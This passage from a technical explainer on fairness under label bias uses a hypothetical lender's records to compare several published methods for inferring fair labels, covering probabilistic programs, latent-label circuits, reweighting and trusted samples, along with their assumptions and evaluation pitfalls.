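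P(Y* = 1 | x, a) = [P(Y = 1 | x, a) − e] / (s − e).

The lender can estimate the recorded rate P(Y = 1 | x, a) from the files but needs another source for s and e. The methods differ mainly in which source they use.

### What to do with a probability of 62%

*A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi, 2023) describes three ways to use such probabilities. A developer can replace each label with the more likely value, draw a new label at random with the inferred probability, or keep the labels and count each person as partly deserving and partly undeserving. Here is what each method would do to group 0's files, and how an auditor would then measure a classifier that approves everyone with a good grade.

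| Labels for group 0 | Positive labels | Wrong labels | Measured TPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 300 | 200 | 80% | 37% |
| More likely value | 560 | 140 | 89% | 0% |
| Random draw (on average) | 500 | 196 | 80% | 20% |
| Partial counts | 500 | – | 80% | 20% |
| True | 500 | 0 | 80% | 20% |

Choosing the more likely value produces the fewest wrong labels but the worst audit, because it marks all 260 refused applicants with good grades as deserving. A random draw leaves almost as many wrong labels as before, but its errors balance out. Anchlia and Choi acknowledge that choosing the more likely value can bias an audit, though it did well in their own test on synthetic data with ten features. For one classifier in that test, the true gap between groups in true positive rates was 19.7 points. The estimated gap was 19.5 points with the more likely labels, 17.4 with random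 draws, 17.0 with partial counts and 4.1 with the recorded labels. With only one weak feature, as in the lender's files, partial counts are much safer.

(Their introductory example contains a slip. They describe a classifier as satisfying equality of odds on the fair labels because its true positive rate is 75% in both groups, but its false positive rates are 67% and 17%. It satisfies only equal opportunity.)

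### Writing the bias as a program

*ProbLog4Fairness* builds the assumed error rates into the training of a neural network. The network takes a person's features and outputs h(x), the probability that their fair label is positive. A short probabilistic program for the bias then converts this into a prediction of the recorded label:

P(Y = 1 | x, a) = h(x) × (1 − p₋) + (1 − h(x)) × p₊,

where p₋ is the chance that bias turns a positive label in that group negative, and p₊ the chance that it turns a negative one positive. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded labels. The developer then removes the program and uses h on its own. For group 0 in the lender's files, p₋ is 0.4 and p₊ is 0, so the network can match the 48% approval rate for good grades only by outputting 0.8.

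The programs can combine several kinds of bias. For example, if a feature is distorted, the program averages the network's predictions over the fair values that the recorded value might represent, weighted by their probabilities.

The developer has to supply p₋ and p₊. The network can't learn them along with the fair labels, because an approval rate of 48% could mean that officers approved 60% of the deserving when 80% of applicants were deserving, or 80% of the deserving when 60% were. The researchers suggest using earlier studies of the bias or a small sample that has both fair and recorded labels. To be within ε of the true rate with confidence γ, they show that it is enough to have

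n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − γ)) / (2ε²)

people in the sample. An error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 184 people from group 0 whose fair label is positive. In World One only half the group is deserving, so reviewers would have to re-examine about 370 applications. The formula covers the worst case, and the usual normal approximation suggests that about 92 deserving people would do when the rate is near 40%.

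However, an error of ten percentage points in the assumed mislabelling rate would change the lender's estimate substantially. If the lender assumed a rate of 50%, it would infer that 96% of people with good grades in group 0 were deserving. If it assumed 30%, it would infer 69%. The researchers tested different assumed rates on synthetic data whose true rate was 30%. Accuracy on the fair labels was highest when the assumed rate was correct, and small errors reduced it only slightly.

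### Choosing the fair base rate

A lender who doesn't know the error rates might have a view about how many people in each group deserve approval. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, calculate the error rates from such a view. Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, a) = P(Y* = 1 | Y = 1, a) × P(Y = 1 | a) / P(Y* = 1 | a).

The recorded base rate, P(Y = 1 | a), comes from the data. The user chooses the fair base rate in the denominator because, according to Kehrenberg and colleagues, it can't be estimated from the data. If the fair base rate is higher than the recorded one, they set the remaining term to 1, which assumes that everyone with a positive record deserves one. With a fair base rate of 50%, the result for group 0 in the lender's files is 1 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the method recovers the 40% mislabelling rate (1 − 0.6).

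For parity, they usually set the target to the average of the recorded rates, which is 40% here. That target implies that officers refused a quarter of the deserving people in group 0 and approved a sixth of the undeserving people in group 1. Both implications are false in World One, but the resulting classifier would still approve people with good grades and refuse the rest. With a target of 30%, however, the method would treat group 0's records as correct, and a classifier with access to group membership would refuse everyone in group 0.

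On the Adult dataset, an ordinary classifier gave positive predictions to women at 0.32 times the rate for men. The corrected version raised this ratio to 0.65, and to 0.71 when it could use sex in its predictions. Accuracy on the recorded labels fell by less than one percentage point. An older method that only reweights the training data did about as well without using sex in its predictions, with a ratio of 0.64.

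Kehrenberg and colleagues also offer a version for equality of odds, in which P(Y* = 1 | Y, a) is the same for both groups. This is again the condition Y* ⊥ A | Y, which biased decisions generally violate because the record Y is a collider. The labels this version infers are better understood as a way to equalize error rates on the records than as estimates of merit.

### Assuming equal groups and learning the rest

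Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, let the data determine the error rates and the fair base rate, under two assumptions. The groups are equally deserving (Y* ⊥ A), and label errors don't depend on the features (Y ⊥ X | Y*, A). Together these give

P(x, a, y, y*) = P(a) × P(y*) × P(y | y*, a) × P(x | y*, a).

Without the second assumption, the features, group and recorded label could depend on one another in any way, so a model could fit the data perfectly while giving everyone the same fair label, Y*.

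They represent this distribution with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can calculate probabilities quickly and exactly. The circuit has four branches at the top, one for each combination of fair label and group. The weight of each branch is P(a) × P(y*), which imposes the first assumption. Each branch multiplies a distribution for the recorded label by one for the features, which imposes the second.

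To fit the circuit, they use expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates two steps. It calculates each person's probability of a positive fair label from the current parameters, then re-estimates the parameters as if those probabilities were partial counts. EM can settle on different answers depending on where it starts, and one of them swaps "deserving" and "undeserving" throughout. Choi and colleagues therefore start from Y* = Y, since a fair record would need no correction. (A working program has to start slightly away from this point, because EM never changes a probability that is exactly 0.)

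The starting point has more influence than it might seem. These two assumptions are the ones behind the interval test that Favier and colleagues apply to label bias, and under them the lender's files fit any fair base rate from 37.5% to 62.5%. Here are three histories that produce exactly the same files:

| Fair base rate | Group 1: deserving / undeserving approved | Group 0: deserving / undeserving approved | Refused applicants in group 0 with good grades who were deserving |
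|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 100% / 20% | 80% / 0% | 23% |
| 50% (World One) | 100% / 0% | 60% / 0% | 62% |
| 62.5% | 80% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 100% |

No amount of data of this kind would favour one history over another. Choosing the history closest to the records doesn't decide between the first two either, because each contains 200 wrong labels.

More features can help if we assume something about how they relate to one another. An earlier model by Calders and Verwer treated all the features as independent given the fair label and group. Choi and colleagues dropped this assumption because it is unrealistic, and their circuit fitted all three of their real datasets better. But the assumption also provided information about Y*, so a more flexible model has less information for estimating it.

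On Adult, the circuit with a latent fair label gave men an average prediction 2.8 points higher than women. The gap was 13.2 points for a circuit that had no fair label and made the recorded label independent of sex. The second circuit also fitted the data worse, and Choi and colleagues argue that a parity guarantee is only as reliable as the model's fit to the data. In their example, a classifier's average prediction is 0.65 in one group and 0.52 in the other. Someone who wrongly assumed that the features had the same uniform distribution in both groups would calculate 0.55 for each and conclude that the classifier was fair.

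### Correcting the labels by reweighting

Suppose the people who assigned the labels were trying to be accurate. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, turn this idea into an assumption. Among all labellings with a given amount of bias, the recorded one is the closest to the fair one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It follows that

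P(Y = y | x) ∝ P(Y* = y | x) × exp(−λ × c(x, y)),

where c encodes the fairness criterion that the fair labels satisfy and λ the strength of the bias.

For parity, c depends only on the label and the group. The bias then multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, and a developer can undo it by giving more weight to the group's positive examples and less to its negative ones. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the biased labels with the correct weights is equivalent to training on the fair ones, although the mix of features changes somewhat. Their algorithm finds the weights by training a classifier, measuring how far it is from parity, adjusting λ and training again.

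Selection bias multiplies the odds by a constant factor, as Favier and colleagues showed, but random mislabelling multiplies the probabilities. In World One, mislabelling multiplies the odds of a positive label by 0.23 for group 0 applicants with good grades (from 4 to 0.92) and by 0.55 for those with poor grades. Reweighting group 0 until its average prediction matches group 1's 50% multiplies the recorded odds by about 2.8. The algorithm then estimates that 72% of people with good grades and 28% of those with poor grades deserve approval, when the true shares are 80% and 20%. The classifier still makes the right decisions with a cut-off of 50%, but a lender that used its probabilities to set interest rates would charge the wrong amounts.

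Jiang and Nachum compared their method with an unconstrained classifier, adjusting the predictions after training, and a standard form of constrained training. Across five datasets and four fairness criteria, their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of 20 comparisons. On Adult, it reduced the parity violation from 0.117 to 0.004, while error on the recorded labels rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in American communities, that error rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Because the error is measured against the recorded labels, it can't show whether the classifier became worse at predicting the fair outcome.

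A further test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. The researchers changed 20% of the training labels to "2" and set the algorithm to predict "2" 10% of the time, its true frequency. Accuracy on the true labels was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training, 94.1% for constrained training and 97.9% for training on the true labels. The mislabelling didn't have the form the theory assumes, but rough weights are good enough here because an image nearly always identifies its digit.

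### Other assumptions that can replace equal base rates

Doctors fail to record many cases of intimate partner violence, and they miss a different share of cases in different groups. To compare its frequency between groups, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, assume that every recorded case is real, that doctors miss cases at random within each group, and that the same symptoms imply the same chance of the condition in every group (Y* ⊥ A | X). Then

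P(Y = 1 | x, a) = P(Y* = 1 | x) × s,

where s is the group's rate of diagnosis. We can double the first factor and halve the second without changing the data, so nobody can recover how common the condition is. But the unknown multiplier cancels when we divide one group's average by the other's.

In Favier and colleagues' Dataset A, where women's recorded rate was two thirds of men's for every degree, these assumptions make the fair base rate 1.8 times as high for men as for women, compared with 2.6 times in the records. The method estimates the part of the gap that mislabelling explains, without assuming that the groups are equal.

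If a model that also lets group and symptoms interact fits the records clearly better, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but a good fit without the interaction doesn't prove them right. In simulations using real hospital visits, Shanmugam and Pierson recovered the ratio more accurately than earlier methods. On the actual records, they estimated that partner violence was more common among unmarried patients, in line with earlier research.

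A lender with several imperfect measures of merit can also estimate each measure's error rates from how often the measures agree. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) does this by assuming that the measures' errors are independent given the true label. In one group, two yes-or-no measures give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each measure. Three measures give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is generally enough to solve for all the unknowns. Independence is hard to guarantee, though. Three loan officers who share a prejudice will agree with one another, and because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, its estimates of their error rates would be too low.

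### A few trusted labels

Trusted labels can supply the error rates directly. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) first trains a classifier on the corrupted labels and then averages its predictions over trusted examples of each true class. This works when the features nearly determine the true label, as they do in many image datasets.

It would fail on the lender's files. For group 0, a classifier trained on the records predicts approval with probability 0.48 for a good grade and 0.12 for a poor one. The average prediction for deserving applicants, four fifths of whom have good grades, is 41%, although the officers approved 60% of them. The average for undeserving applicants is 19%, although the officers approved none. If the lender has both the reviewers' verdict and the original decision for the same applicants, it should simply count how often they differ.

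City governments have a similar problem with potholes and rats. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 9.6 million complaints from New York residents with about a million inspection ratings. The complaints cover 139 types of problem, but the ratings cover only five. The model, which learns from both sources at once, predicts a neighbourhood's rating, then uses that rating and the neighbourhood's demographics to predict whether anyone will complain.

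On real data, the model's predictions were 5.3 times as strongly correlated with inspectors' ratings as those of a model trained on complaints alone. Among neighbourhoods in the same condition, people complained more where incomes were higher and a larger share of residents were white. The researchers removed inspections that complaints had triggered, because these would have made the trusted sample depend on the bias they wanted to measure. A lender would have the same problem if it re-examined only the refusals that applicants appealed.

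When the outcome is a continuous score, experts might know the overall distribution of fair scores as well as the scores of a few people. Brotto, Loubes and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Models by Using Weakly Supervised Learning*, train a network G to turn biased scores into fair ones by minimising

(squared error on the people with known fair scores) + λ × (distance between the distribution of G's outputs and the fair distribution).

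The distribution alone can't identify anyone's score, because exchanging two people's scores leaves it unchanged. The known scores help determine which score each person should get. Brotto and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, and they took the fair distribution from everyone's true scores with the link to individuals removed. An insurer would rarely know the fair distribution that accurately.

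### When the groups really differ

World Two produces the same files as World One, but its officers were right about everyone. A method that assumes equal groups and arrives at a fair base rate of 50% will count 200 of the refused applicants in group 0 as deserving, when none of those 200 were. It will estimate that 80% of the group's applicants with good grades deserve a loan, when the true share is 48%. If the lender approves all 500 of these applicants, 260 of the loans will go to undeserving people.

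An audit that used the inferred labels would also give wrong results. A perfect classifier would appear to approve only 60% of deserving people in group 0, compared with 100% in group 1. A classifier that approved everyone with a good grade would seem to satisfy equality of odds, even though its true false positive rates are 20% in group 1 and 37% in group 0. The lender could not detect these errors from the training process, because the model would fit the files perfectly.

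Shanmugam and Pierson's method would estimate equal base rates here, although group 1's is 1.67 times group 0's. The error arises because the same credit grade implies less merit in group 0. They found that their method understates the difference between groups in such cases, where the same features imply a higher chance of a positive outcome in the group with the higher base rate.

Methods that use measured error rates don't have this problem. In World Two, reviewers would find no mislabelled applicants, so p₋ would be 0 and the program would not change the labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* tests such a situation with synthetic data in which the fair base rates differ and some labels are also biased. Given the correct error rates, the method produced a selection gap close to that of a classifier trained on fair labels. The competing methods pushed the gap towards zero, removing the real difference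 along with the bias.

### Judging labels that nobody recorded

In World One, a model that copies the officers is 100% accurate on the records and 90% accurate on merit, while a model that predicts merit perfectly is 90% accurate on the records. Choosing a method by its accuracy on recorded labels would therefore favour the one that repeats the bias. For the same reason, Favier and colleagues call the well-known trade-off between fairness and accuracy false when both are measured on biased data.

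Agreement with the recorded labels is no better a test of the method. Anchlia and Choi used Choi and colleagues' circuit to infer fair labels, and found that 98% of them matched the recorded labels for COMPAS and 97% for Adult. They conclude that developers can use the inferred labels with confidence. But a method that changed no labels would score 100%, so these figures show only that the circuit changed few.

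Their synthetic results are better evidence because they knew the fair labels in that data. The inferred labels were right for 90% to 94% of people, whereas only 78% of recorded labels would have been right under the error rates that Choi and colleagues used to generate such data. A logistic regression predicted the fair labels with 60.6% accuracy when trained on the recorded labels, 72.0% after the correction, and 72.1% when trained on the fair labels.

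The researchers generate synthetic data from a model that satisfies the method's assumptions. In these data, the groups are equally deserving and the label errors don't depend on the features. Success therefore shows that the method can find the fair labels when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for a lender's applicants.

*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) instead adds errors to the labels of standard datasets and measures how well different methods remove them. For the case where no clean test labels are available, it also applies the correction method to the test labels. This makes the evaluation partly circular, because any mistake the method makes in both the training and test labels will look like success.

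A few datasets have both kinds of label. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) uses social media posts that annotators both classified as hate speech or not and rated on eight dimensions, such as incitement to violence. The ratings are less prone to bias but much more expensive to collect. *ABCFair* (2024) trained several fairness methods on biased labels from a dataset about school performance. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when tested on biased labels but more accurate when tested on unbiased ones. The methods with the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

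*ProbLog4Fairness* uses records of 856 students, including their actual exam results. In an earlier study, Lenders and Calders had primed people to be biased against boys, then asked them to guess from each student's file whether the student had passed. Its network, trained on these guesses, predicted the actual results better than competing methods did, although those methods appeared more accurate when tested against the biased guesses. Two simplified programs did better still, including one that assumed nobody had wrongly guessed that a failing student had passed. The researchers think the full program may have done worse because of poor estimates of that error, since only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed.

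They repeated the exercise with celebrity photographs labelled by whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Other researchers had already corrected these labels. The original errors were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones, and whether the picture was blurry. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for one, so a lender that modelled only one source of bias might leave much of the bias in place.

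In both experiments, the researchers estimated the error rates from the fair labels, which gave their method information that the competing methods lacked. This is a reasonable way to test the method, but a lender would have to rely on a small reviewed sample, so its estimates would be less precise.
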